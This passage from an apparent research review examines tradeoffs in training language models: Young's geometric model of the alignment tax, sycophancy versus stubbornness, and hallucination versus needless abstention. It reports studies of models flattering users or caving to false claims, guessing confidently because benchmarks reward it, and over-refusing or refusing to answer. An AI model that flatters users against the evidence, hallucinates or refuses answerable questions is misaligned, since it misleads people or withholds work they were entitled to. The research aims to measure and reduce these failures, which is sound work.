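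The experiments suggest that safety training interferes with reasoning, but that this interference is avoidable. If safety and reasoning shared a deficit, correcting it should make a model both safer and better at reasoning than before. But the remedies mostly just limit the loss of reasoning ability. The few gains in reasoning were small, and SAVeR²'s could be due to its direct training in mathematics and programming.

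It is less clear how much of the remaining loss of reasoning ability developers could avoid. No study has shown that any of these remedies preserves reasoning, resists jailbreaks and keeps over-refusal low together. LoRA came closest to preserving reasoning, but Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured neither jailbreaks nor over-refusal.

### A geometric model of the tax

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) offers a way to calculate how much of the capability loss a perfect method could avoid. It treats training as a shift in a language model's internal activations, where one direction represents safety and another represents a capability such as mathematics. The shift has a maximum size B, because developers limit how far training may move a model from its starting point. Its effect on safety or on the capability is how far it moves the activations along the corresponding direction.

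If the two directions are at an angle α, and C is the change in capability, the largest possible safety gain is

S = C · cos α + sin α · √(B² − C²).

Suppose B = 1 and α = 120°, so the two directions partly oppose each other. If the developer cares only about safety, the whole shift goes in the safety direction, which raises safety by 1 and lowers capability by 0.5. If the developer allows no loss of capability (C = 0), safety rises by sin 120° = 0.87. If the developer allows half the loss (C = −0.25), safety rises by 0.96. In this example, the developer can avoid much of the capability loss by giving up a little safety.

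A poor method can do much worse. With the safety and capability directions still 120° apart, a shift that points 30° away from the safety direction raises safety by 0.87. This shift leaves capability unchanged if it leans towards the capability direction, but lowers it by 0.87 if it leans the other way. Both shifts are the same size and improve safety by the same amount, so the entire loss in the second case is avoidable interference.

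The table shows how the results depend on the angle. The tax rate, Young's measure of how much a capability will decline, equals cos² α for a single capability.

| Angle | Capability change if only safety matters | Safety gain if capability stays fixed | Tax rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0° | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| 60° | +0.5 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 | 1 |

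Because the tax rate squares the cosine, it is 0.25 at both 60° and 120°, even though safety training improves the capability in one case and damages it in the other. A developer who used the tax rate to predict losses before training, as Young proposes, could protect a capability that training would have improved. Using the cosine itself would avoid this problem.

The same confusion affects the paper's account of the extreme cases. At 0° the formula reduces to S = C, so safety and capability rise together, but Young describes an angle near 0° as the hardest case, where any gain in safety reduces capability by nearly as much. The full tradeoff is at 180°. Elsewhere, Young recognizes that a gain in capability can also help safety, and calls this a negative tax.

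The sign also matters for the choice of method. Removing every part of an update that affects general ability, as Sun, Zhang and colleagues do, holds capability fixed. This helps at 120°, but at 60° it gives up 0.13 of safety and 0.5 of capability with no benefit. The correction in SAVeR² applies only when the two goals conflict, so it would leave the update at 60° unchanged.

Young notes that his model describes only small shifts and average behaviour, so it doesn't cover attacks designed to find a language model's weakest points. It also assumes that a straight direction can represent safety. It may not apply to training that cuts reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%, because that is a large shift.

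Angles may also predict an intervention's effects poorly. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) examines a steering direction that affected a model's agreement with false claims very differently from its agreement with true ones. The direction overlapped almost equally with the model's activations for both kinds of agreement, so the angles did not explain the difference.

### Will larger models pay less?

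Young divides the overlap between safety and a capability into incidental and intrinsic parts. Incidental overlap arises because a model has to fit many features into a limited number of dimensions, so unrelated features interfere with each other. Intrinsic overlap comes from the tasks themselves. Young suggests that persuasive writing may be an example, because persuading and manipulating people both require understanding what they believe and feel.

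In a space with d dimensions, two random directions have an average squared cosine of 1/d. Incidental overlap should therefore shrink as models get wider, while intrinsic overlap should remain. To tell them apart, Young proposes measuring the tax on each task in models of different widths. If the tax keeps falling as width increases, the overlap is incidental and larger models will largely solve the problem. If it levels off, the overlap is intrinsic. Researchers need to measure each task separately because the total tax could stay constant even with only incidental overlap if the number of capabilities grew as fast as the width.

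The formula also suggests that incidental overlap is too small to explain the losses in Huang and colleagues' experiments. With 4,000 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016, so a shift that raised safety by 1 would change an unrelated capability by about 0.016. Real models don't arrange their features at random, so the true overlap could be larger, but a loss of 31 points is more likely to come from intrinsic overlap or a poor training method. The scaling test therefore needs a training method that does little avoidable damage, because changes in that damage could hide the trend in the overlap.

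Young left the test to future work, and nobody seems to have published an attempt at it. Canale proposes measuring how much capability is lost to safety at different model sizes, which would come close. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* instead measured how much training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters needed to reach a safety target. It counted a target as met only if the model's score on a general knowledge test stayed within 2 points of its starting value, so its results can't show how that loss changes with size. Yuan relates the uneven losses on three tasks to Young's model, but tested only one model size.

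A proper test would also need the same training recipe at every size. *aiXamine* (2026) finds that a model's balance between safety and usefulness depends more on how developers train it after pretraining than on its size. Comparing a small model from one company with a large one from another would therefore reveal little about overlap. Bai and colleagues compared many sizes within one family and found losses in the small models but gains in the large ones. However, they trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together, so the gains may have nothing to do with safety.

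## Sycophancy and stubbornness

Refusal training can weaken a model's reasoning, and training against sycophancy carries a similar risk. Sycophancy means changing or shaping an answer to agree with the user when the evidence does not support it. A model that learns to resist mistaken users may also become stubborn, keeping a wrong answer after a user has given a valid correction.

A model with a higher threshold for changing its answer when a user disagrees gives in less often to users who are wrong, but also rejects more valid corrections. If models fail in both ways because they can't distinguish pressure (such as bare insistence) from evidence, the two failures come from a shared deficit, and improving that ability would reduce both.

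### Why a test needs both kinds of disagreement

Many tests of sycophancy wait until a model has answered correctly, ask "Are you sure?" and count how often it gives up the right answer. A model that never changes an answer gets a perfect score. In *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026), the open-weight model OLMo-2 7B kept every answer, right or wrong, when it had to respond to a challenge immediately. When it could write a full reply first, it abandoned 19.7% of its right answers but corrected 33.7% of its wrong ones.

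A two-sided test checks whether a model resists wrong pushback and also accepts valid correction. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, built one from trivia dialogues. In half of them, the model has given the right answer and another speaker argues for a wrong one, while in the other half the model is wrong and the speaker is right. They trained versions of Llama-3.1-70B to resist persuasion, to accept it, or to do each when appropriate. The d' values below are new calculations that use the share of wrong answers corrected as the hit rate (H) and the share of right answers abandoned as the false-alarm rate (F).

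| Training | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | d' |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 0.4 |
| Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 0.2 |
| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | −1.1 |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 1.3 |

On a one-sided "Are you sure?" test, the resist-only version's accuracy fell by only 0.4 points after the challenge, compared with 33 points for the untrained model. But its accuracy before the challenge was 43.9%, down from 73.1%, partly because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions.

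Training on both kinds of dialogue reduced both errors, so the original model was not on the tradeoff frontier. In a smaller model trained the same way, the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative alone predicted with 96% accuracy whether it would switch. The training apparently taught it to adopt whichever answer it found more plausible. That works well for trivia it half remembers, but the model might still reject a true correction that it finds implausible.

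### Evidence for a tradeoff

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measured how one-sided training affects whether models accept valid corrections. The researchers took 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly and added a hesitant suggestion from the user, "I think the answer is", followed by the right answer. Three models fine-tuned to disagree with mistaken users accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections. The study gives no figure for the models before training, so it is unknown how much the training lowered acceptance. When the researchers instead prompted the models to think step by step, the models accepted 60.9% to 75.2%.

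*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compares models before and after training. After a model answered, it received either a user's unsupported claim that a wrong answer was right or a reference note supporting the right answer. Caving is the share of right answers the model gave up after the user's claim, and updating is the share of wrong answers it corrected after the note. The table gives the change in both rates for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points. PopQA asks about obscure people and things, and EX-FEVER asks models to check factual claims.

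| Training examples | Caving, PopQA | Updating, PopQA | Caving, EX-FEVER | Updating, EX-FEVER |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Resist pressure | −41.9 | +9.6 | −32.9 | −53.7 |
| Accept evidence | −26.4 | +11.5 | +4.2 | −12.5 |
| Both | −46.9 | +13.5 | −26.4 | +0.9 |

Training the model to resist pressure badly damaged its use of evidence on EX-FEVER, but improved both resistance and use of evidence on PopQA. Ma and colleagues emphasize that the tradeoff can persist even when a model is trained for both goals at once. But with this joint training, both behaviours improved in nine of the 16 combinations of model and dataset they tested. Three of the seven failures came from Qwen3-8B, which had rarely given in to pressure before. After joint training, it gave in more often and generally updated more on evidence too, as it would if its threshold for changing answers had dropped.

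Newer and larger models show a similar link. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) added claims to multiple-choice questions and varied their source. Half the claims contradicted a right answer and half corrected a wrong one. Claude Opus 5 adopted the claim 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% when it came from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%.

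Opus 5 is much better than Sonnet 5 if we measure only caving, but it hardly distinguished between users and trustworthy sources. If we calculate d' from these rates, using trustworthy sources for the hit rate (H) and users for the false-alarm rate (F), we get about 0.2 for Opus 5 and 1.3 for Sonnet 5. This measures sensitivity to the source rather than accuracy, because both users and sources were wrong half the time.

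Shapira and colleagues point out that comparisons across models can mislead, because some models may simply hold their initial answers more firmly. They therefore tested simple remedies within each model, such as system prompts that warned against deferring to the user. The remedies made models defer to users less often, but also made them follow trustworthy sources less often. The two drops had a correlation of 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for two open-weight ones, so the remedies acted much like a stricter threshold for changing an answer.

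The researchers suggest that models cave more because they give too much weight to any claim they read than because they seek the user's approval. Telling models that only a private grader would see the answer made little difference to how often they adopted a user's false claim. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. If this account is right, sycophancy and stubbornness could still share a deficit, since a model might weigh all claims with the same crude process.

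### Shared components inside the model

Shapira and colleagues looked for a common mechanism by estimating which weights in two open-weight models contributed most to caving, then setting 1,000 of them to zero out of billions. The models caved less, including on new questions and wordings, and kept most of their general abilities. But they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the search using only examples of following reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original search with different examples of caving.

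As with the attention heads involved in both hallucination and refusal, this overlap doesn't establish a tradeoff. The two searches also selected mostly different weights. Shapira and colleagues think targeted training could reduce sycophancy while preserving useful updating.

Ma and colleagues found an even larger overlap among the most influential components. They also found cosine similarities of 0.40 to 0.84 between the average change in activations after pressure and the average change after evidence. They measured both changes against a conversation with no follow-up message, so some of the similarity may come from the presence of a second message. Lee found a similarity of 0.785 between the directions for caving and self-correction, but withdrew the measurement because directions computed from randomly shuffled labels reached 0.6 to 0.9.

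When Ma and colleagues removed the overlap between the two directions before steering, the number of settings that improved updating without increasing caving rose from 5 to 10 out of 36. The gain is modest and comes from a single dataset.

### Training and checking the model's reasoning

Beigi and colleagues attribute sycophancy to models accepting users' claims without checking them against what the models know. Their remedy, SMART, first searches for useful lines of reasoning and then uses reinforcement learning to make them more likely. The training rewards correct final answers and each step that reduces the model's uncertainty about the answer. If a model considers two answers equally likely, its uncertainty is 1 bit. A reasoning step that moves the odds to 90:10 reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 bits and earns a reward of 0.53 before scaling. A step that made the model equally confident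 in the wrong answer would earn the same reward, so the reward for correct final answers is essential.

The table compares methods on questions that included a user's wrong belief and on the 1,000 valid corrections.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, right despite a wrong user | Qwen2.5-7B, valid corrections accepted | Mistral-7B, right despite a wrong user | Mistral-7B, valid corrections accepted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
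| Fine-tuning to disagree | 21.6% | 46.7% | 23.8% | 27.4% |
| Step-by-step prompt | 7.5% | 73.3% | 9.3% | 60.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 37.0% | 50.2% | 31.4% | 35.9% |
| SMART | 50.3% | 79.6% | 42.6% | 64.8% |

Without any user opinion, Qwen answered 56.7% of the questions correctly and Mistral 48.4%, so SMART recovered most of the accuracy lost when users were wrong. With SMART, the three models also accepted between 64.8% and 79.6% of valid corrections. Fine-tuning to disagree did far worse on both measures, so it left the models well short of the frontier.

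With the step-by-step prompt, models accepted many valid corrections but also gave in to almost every user who was wrong, apparently because they used their reasoning to justify whatever the user had suggested. SMART's success must therefore depend on what its training rewards and not on reasoning alone, though the experiments don't isolate the ability to weigh evidence.

Some overlap between right and wrong suggestions is also unavoidable in these tests. A user who says "I think the answer is X" provides no evidence, so a right suggestion differs from a wrong one only in how well it fits the model's existing knowledge. Shapira and colleagues argue that a change of answer should count as justified if the available evidence supports it, whether or not the new answer is right. By that standard, some of the "valid" corrections in Beigi and colleagues' test gave the model little reason to change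 its answer.

In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, Chang (2026) uses a judge model that doesn't know the right answer to check whether another model's answer follows from its written reasoning. For example, the judge rejects a reply that disputes the user's hint but then adopts it. The answering model then tries again, with the judge's feedback and an instruction to ignore all user hints.

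On 500 school mathematics problems, GPT-5.1 accepted none of the wrong hints with this method, compared with 7.8% to 11.4% with four other prompting methods. But it accepted only 88% of valid hints, while with the other methods it accepted all of them. The two error rates therefore add up to 12 percentage points, compared with 7.8 for the best alternative. On these figures, the method seems to make the model more reluctant to accept any hint rather than better at telling valid hints from wrong ones.

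But the model could still solve the problem itself after rejecting a hint, and Chang reports that rejected hints mainly increased the amount of text it generated. Overall accuracy was 90.5%, compared with 84.2% to 86.1% for the other methods. This advantage may not hold for questions that the model can't solve alone, where a valid correction matters most.

The 0.0% figure is also less reliable than it looks. GPT-3.5 never caved with Chang's method in the main comparison either, but in another set of runs on the same problems, it caved 24.4% to 32.0% of the time, depending on which model served as the judge.

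### Steering attention from pressure to evidence

*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests the shared-deficit explanation more directly by marking which words in the prompt are pressure and which are evidence. The model first quotes the parts of the prompt that contain unsupported user claims and the parts that contain relevant information. When the model answers, the method adjusts its attention, which determines how much each token influences the processing of later ones. It reduces attention to the unsupported claims and increases attention to the relevant information.

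If pressure tokens receive a share s of the attention, multiplying their weight by α changes the share to

s′ = αs / (1 − (1 − α)s).

With s = 20% and α = 0.3, for example, the share falls to 7%. The other tokens make up the remaining 93%, in the same proportions to one another as before.

The researchers tested each question with a wrong user claim, with a passage supporting a different answer, and with both. They also included correct user claims and passages supporting the model's answer, to check whether it changed its answer unnecessarily. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B, with newly calculated d' values.

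| Method | Followed the user's wrong claim | Followed the passage | d' |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 24.5% | 50.5% | 0.7 |
| Filtering the prompt | 9.3% | 31.3% | 0.8 |
| Emphasizing the passage during decoding | 42.6% | 53.8% | 0.3 |
| Attention steering, random tokens | 30.2% | 42.0% | 0.3 |
| Attention steering, chosen tokens | 6.0% | 60.2% | 1.8 |

Filtering the prompt mostly made the model less likely to change its answer. Attention steering reduced both sycophancy and stubbornness, and the random-token control shows that the choice of words mattered. With stronger suppression (α = 0), the model followed only 1.9% of wrong claims, but its accuracy when the user was right fell from 97.3% to 92.9%.

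Prompting also helped, though less than attention steering. In a two-turn version of the test, a prompt telling Qwen3.5-9B to distinguish unsupported claims from contextual information raised its use of the passage from 30.1% to 52.6% when the passage competed with an unsupported claim, while attention steering raised it to 75.1%. The prompts in Shapira and colleagues' study warned only about the user, which may be why they also suppressed useful updating.

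However, the passages in He and colleagues' test support a false answer by design, and the benchmark counts following them as correct. It measures whether a model uses the information it receives, regardless of whether that information is reliable. A model steered this way might become more vulnerable to false documents, in which case steering would reduce one failure while increasing another. The steered model also still failed to follow the passage in about 40% of cases.

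### How reply length changes the result

How a model responds to a challenge also depends on how much it can write before it commits to an answer. Lee asked four small open-weight models multiple-choice questions and took their first answers without letting them reason. The user then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models could write up to a set number of tokens before giving a final answer. The table compares short and long replies to the same questions. MMLU covers a broad range of academic subjects, and ARC covers school science. The d' values are new.

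| Model and test | Token limit | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy | d' |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 | 1.0 |
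| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 | 1.8 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 256 | 16.9% | 27.3% | +1.2 | 0.4 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 1,024 | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 | 0.4 |

When allowed longer replies, the Qwen models corrected about 2 to 3.5 times as many wrong answers, though how often they caved changed much less. Qwen's accuracy gains with long replies were statistically significant, but OLMo's could be due to chance.

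Lee also gives a condition for when a challenge helps. Let a be accuracy before the challenge, c the share of wrong answers corrected and k the share of right answers abandoned. The change in accuracy is

Δ = (1 − a)c − ak,

so the challenge raises accuracy only if a < c/(c + k). For Qwen3-4B on MMLU, this limit was 59% with short replies and 76% with long ones. The model's initial accuracy of 66% lay between the two, so the same challenge went from slightly harmful to helpful.

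The more accurate a model is, the more right answers it can lose when challenged. In Chang's tests of causal judgment, GPT-5.2 corrected 64.9% of its wrong answers after a similar challenge and abandoned only 12.7% of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell from 87.8% to 84.5%, because at those rates a challenge lowers any accuracy that starts above 83.6%. A model with 95% accuracy would have to correct wrong answers at 19 times the rate at which it abandoned right ones to stay at 95%.

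Lee's results may reflect the effect of reasoning more than the effect of pushback. The model gave its first answer without any reasoning, so the follow-up was its first chance to work through the question. A neutral request to think again, with the same token limit, would show how much the user's doubt contributed. The challenge also contained no evidence, so the experiment can't show whether longer replies help models recognise a valid correction.

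*Not One Belief* (2026) found no such benefit. In conversational question answering, empty challenges made models abandon right answers, but neither challenges nor repeated questions corrected wrong ones. The difference might come from the task or from how much the models wrote before answering.

Lee also tested whether caving and self-correction share an internal signal. Lee trained a classifier on a model's activations to predict when the model would correct a wrong answer, then used it to predict when the model would abandon a right one. Adding the classifier to the model's confidence improved these predictions when replies were short, but not when they were long. The activations were recorded before the reply in both cases, so the difference must come from what the models wrote afterwards.

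When Qwen3-4B had to answer without reasoning, steering it reduced caving from 6.1% to zero but also cut correction from 13.8% to 1.5%. Lee then steered the model towards keeping its answer only when a classifier predicted that the answer was right. This raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points, whereas steering based on which answers were actually right raised it by 6.9. For this model, then, the missing information was whether its first answer was correct, which would have allowed it to avoid both errors more often.

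### More than one kind of sycophancy

A model that weighs evidence well could still flatter its users. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) argues that agreement with false claims and exaggerated praise are separate behaviours. If they also have different causes, no single fix will remove both. The paper considers only questions that the model can answer correctly when the user expresses no opinion, so that ignorance doesn't count as sycophancy.

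Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divide agreement into three kinds, based on warmth, flattery and avoidance of conflict. They used system prompts to induce each kind in a Gemma-2 model across 948 situations. A classifier given only the replies identified the kind 57.8% of the time, but all three were perfectly separable in the model's activations.

This separation is weak evidence of different causes, because the activations could reflect the different system prompts. Jain and colleagues still got 96.7% accuracy when they induced the three kinds through the situation alone, but a classifier might then recognise the type of situation instead. They also found that the three kinds shared a dominant direction and relied on largely the same attention heads, so a single fix could target all three.

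Shapira and colleagues' pruning experiment is more informative because it intervened on the model. Removing the weights that supported caving on factual questions had no consistent effect on overly positive feedback about users' work, or on excessive validation of their feelings and moral views. The evidence for a shared deficit therefore mainly covers factual disagreements, where a model can check a claim against a source or information it learned in training. There is no such claim to check when a user shares a poem and hopes for praise.

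Even in factual disagreements, a model can say the user is right to please them and still keep its own answer. In Lee's experiment, OLMo-2 opened about 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right" but abandoned only 19.7% of its correct answers. A fix that stopped it from abandoning correct answers might not stop the false concessions.

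## Hallucination and needless abstention

In Lee's experiments, Qwen3-4B could have avoided both caving and stubbornness more often with information about whether its first answer was right. A model needs the same information to decide whether to answer at all. If it confidently states a falsehood, it hallucinates. If it says "I don't know" when it had the right answer, it abstains needlessly. Making a model less willing to answer reduces the first error and increases the second. A model that could identify which of its answers were likely to be right would make fewer errors of both kinds.

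### A ten-question example

Suppose a model drafts answers to ten questions and ranks them from most to least confident. Six are right (R) and four are wrong (W), in the order R R W R W R R W R W. The model gives the answers at the top of the list and abstains on the rest. A second model drafts the same answers but ranks them better, in the order R R R R R W R W W W.

| Questions answered | First ranking: wrong answers given | First ranking: right answers withheld | Better ranking: wrong answers given | Better ranking: right answers withheld |
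|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

With either ranking, a model that answers more questions withholds fewer right answers but gives more wrong ones. If both models answer six questions, the one with the better ranking gives half as many wrong answers and withholds half as many right ones.

Researchers measure coverage, the share of questions a model answers, and plot the error rate among those answers against it. At 60% coverage, the error rate is 33% with the first ranking and 17% with the better one. The two curves meet at 100% coverage because the ranking doesn't matter when the model answers every question.

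A common measure of ranking is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. Given all pairs of one right and one wrong answer, it equals the share in which the right answer ranks higher, so a random ranking scores about 0.5. The first ranking orders 16 of the 24 pairs correctly (0.67), and the better one orders 23 correctly (0.96).

### How grading teaches models to guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students taking an exam. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise similar model that admits uncertainty. Developers who optimize for these benchmarks therefore teach their models to guess.

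OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini first. If o4-mini had abstained on half the questions at random, it would have got about 12% right. The newer model therefore probably abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong, but more than half of the answers it did give were wrong.

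Grading can explain why hallucination persists, but Kalai and colleagues trace its origin to pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a model that has only been pretrained to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. This extends a result from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Hallucination is still not inevitable in a finished product because, as OpenAI points out, a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

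Kalai and colleagues propose changing the main benchmarks so that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a stated confidence target. Abstaining still scores 0. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can then expect to score

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. An answer that is 90% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.6, and one that is 60% likely to be right has an expected score of −0.6.

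This rule fixes the threshold but not the ranking. In the ten-question example, with a penalty of 3 points, the model with the first ranking does best by answering only two questions, for a score of 2. It avoids every hallucination but withholds four right answers. The model with the better ranking can answer five questions and score 5.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that the incentive matters. It uses a rescaled version of the same rule, in which a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. In an early experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning on trivia questions. With the usual right-or-wrong reward, the model averaged −0.13 per question under the rescaled rule, worse than if it had never answered. It averaged +0.03 when the training reward included the penalty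 for wrong answers.

However, the penalty-trained model did not clearly outperform the original model with a well-chosen confidence cut-off. Part of the reason may be that this kind of training compares responses to the same question with one another. If the model answers every time, a larger penalty lowers all the rewards equally, so the model gets no signal that it should have abstained.

### Five sources of the gap to an ideal ranking

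An ideal ranking puts every right answer above every wrong one. With such a ranking, a model with 60% accuracy would make no errors until it had answered 60% of the questions. If it answered 80%, its accuracy on those would be 60/80, or 75%. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) call the distance between a model's accuracy and this ideal the selective-classification gap, and divide its causes into five parts.

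| Part | Cause | Can developers reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes noise | The input does not determine the right answer | No |
| Approximation error | The model is too limited to learn the best rule | Yes, with a more capable model |
| Ranking error | Confidence does not track the chance of being right | Yes, with a better confidence signal |
| Statistical noise | The data used to set and test the threshold are limited | Yes, with more data |
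| Optimization error and distribution shift | Training missed the best solution, or the model faces unfamiliar data | Yes, with better training or adaptation |

Bayes noise corresponds to irreducible overlap. Rabanser and Papernot suggest collecting repeated labels to reduce it, but repeated labels can only remove labeling mistakes, not ambiguity in the question.

The main experiments used artificial data and images. More capable networks came closer to the ideal curve, and noisier labels moved them further from it. The gap also grew when a network trained to detect cancer was tested on images from a different hospital system.

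The researchers also compared ways of improving confidence scores. Rescaling the scores made them match actual accuracy more closely but barely changed the gap, because a rescaling that preserves the order leaves the same answers at the top. Averaging five separately trained networks changed the order and reduced the gap most.

In a small test on language models, Gemma 3 had an average gap of 0.107 on MMLU with 4 billion parameters and 0.082 with 12 billion. The smaller model's gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest. Rabanser and Papernot attribute this difference to Bayes noise. But they sorted the questions by how much people and models agreed on them, so the noisiest quarter may include hard questions with clear answers, which a better model could get right.

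The five parts add up to an upper limit on the gap, and one improvement can shrink several of them, so they also can't be read as shares of the gap. The published formula for approximation error can assign an error to a perfect classifier, because it compares the chance that the prediction is right with the chance that the label is 1. If the label is certain to be 0 and the classifier predicts 0, the formula gives the largest possible error.

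### How far better signals improve the ranking

Terven and colleagues' main experiment isolates the effect of ranking. Qwen3-14B drafted an answer to each of 2,000 trivia questions, and different scoring methods determined which drafts were released. The simplest method prompts the model to judge whether its draft is true and uses the probability of "True" as its confidence. Averaged over confidence targets of 65% and 85%, 71.0% of the drafts were released, and 35.7% of the released answers were wrong. Recalibrating the scores reduced the release rate to 20.2% and the error rate to 23.0%, but it only made the threshold stricter, since the ranking was the same and AUROC stayed at 0.779.

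The researchers then trained a separate selector on 8,000 labelled drafts to predict which were right. AUROC rose to 0.852, which corresponds to d' rising from about 1.1 to 1.5. The selector released 30.9% of the drafts, and only 14.5% of those were wrong. Fitting a simple formula to the old scores with the same labels did not produce a similar gain, so the selector must have used information that the old scores missed.

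The gain in coverage came almost entirely from the 85% target, where the recalibrated method released only two answers. At the 65% target, both methods released about 40% of the drafts, but with the selector, wrong answers fell from 9.2% to 6.6% of all questions and right answers rose from 31% to 34%. Because both methods chose from the same drafts, better ranking reduced both hallucination and needless abstention. The selector did not change the answering model, so it avoids the weaker refusals that Mahmoud and colleagues found when they steered a model towards truthfulness.

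Automatic grading probably overstated the error rates. A human reviewer checked 62 responses that it had marked wrong and judged 40 of them right, although correcting these hardly changed the selector's advantage. The selector's results on a second dataset, NQ-Open, are a more serious concern. It raised AUROC from 0.648 to 0.787, but 43.0% of the answers it released were wrong, and it scored worse than a model that always abstains. The researchers had calibrated it only on the first dataset, so its ranking of answers transferred to NQ-Open better than its threshold for releasing them.

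Different signals can also catch different mistakes. Semantic entropy, a common measure of uncertainty, is calculated by sampling several answers and checking how much they differ in meaning. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) found that this measure fails when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. For Qwen3-4B, many right and wrong answers had an entropy of zero. The paper also tested a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations to predict whether its answer would be right. The probe could still tell some of these right and wrong answers apart.

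On TriviaQA, AUROC across four models ranged from 0.75 to 0.88 for semantic entropy and from 0.75 to 0.89 for the probe. Neither method was best for every model, and their scores were only moderately correlated. Combining them generally reduced errors when the models answered the same share of questions, but on the hardest set of medical questions, adding the probe to semantic entropy didn't reliably achieve the target error rates. The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters and gave short answers.

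Probes and selectors need labelled answers. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, tried to do without them. They measured the average log-probability that a model gave to the tokens in its own answer, then trained it to say "I'm not sure" where this was low. Across six models, the signal had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.86. After training, Llama-3.1-8B answered 38% of the questions, and its error rate fell from 44.5% to 16.4%. The same training with labels reduced the error rate to 14.9%, but there was no statistically detectable difference between the two methods on any model.

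This training teaches a model to act on a ranking it already has, so it doesn't remove the tradeoff. Assuming Llama originally answered every question, the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 55.5% to about 32%. Qwen3-4B ended up answering 9% of questions, and the share of all questions it got right fell from 34% to about 7%.

The signal also can't flag errors a model makes with high confidence. Asaria and colleagues report that such errors made up 36% of all items. That figure must come from a much more lenient threshold, because none of the six models in their main comparison answered more than about 7% of the questions incorrectly.

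Models may also fail to use the signals they have. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied questions that have no answer or lack the necessary information. In ten models, the preference for answering over abstaining, measured just before the reply began, separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81. Yet the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. Within a small set of components, typically about 5% of the total, the earlier ones pushed towards an answer and the later ones counteracted them too weakly.

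A small classifier that read these components made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did, and it abstained needlessly 2.5 times less often. This resembles Zhang and colleagues' claim that models recognise harm but don't act on it. However, most trivia questions test whether a model can tell if it has learned the answer, which is different from recognising that a question has no answer.

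### Does instruction tuning hide uncertainty?

Kalai and Vempala noted in 2023 that training after pretraining tends to reduce hallucination but also makes a model's confidence less reliable. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this loss of reliability by comparing five pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. They defined confidence as the average probability of the tokens in an answer and counted errors made with at least 95% confidence. The tuned versions made 10 to 35 times as many of these errors. The percentages below are new calculations from the published counts.

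| Model | Confident answers before tuning | Wrong | Confident answers after tuning | Wrong |
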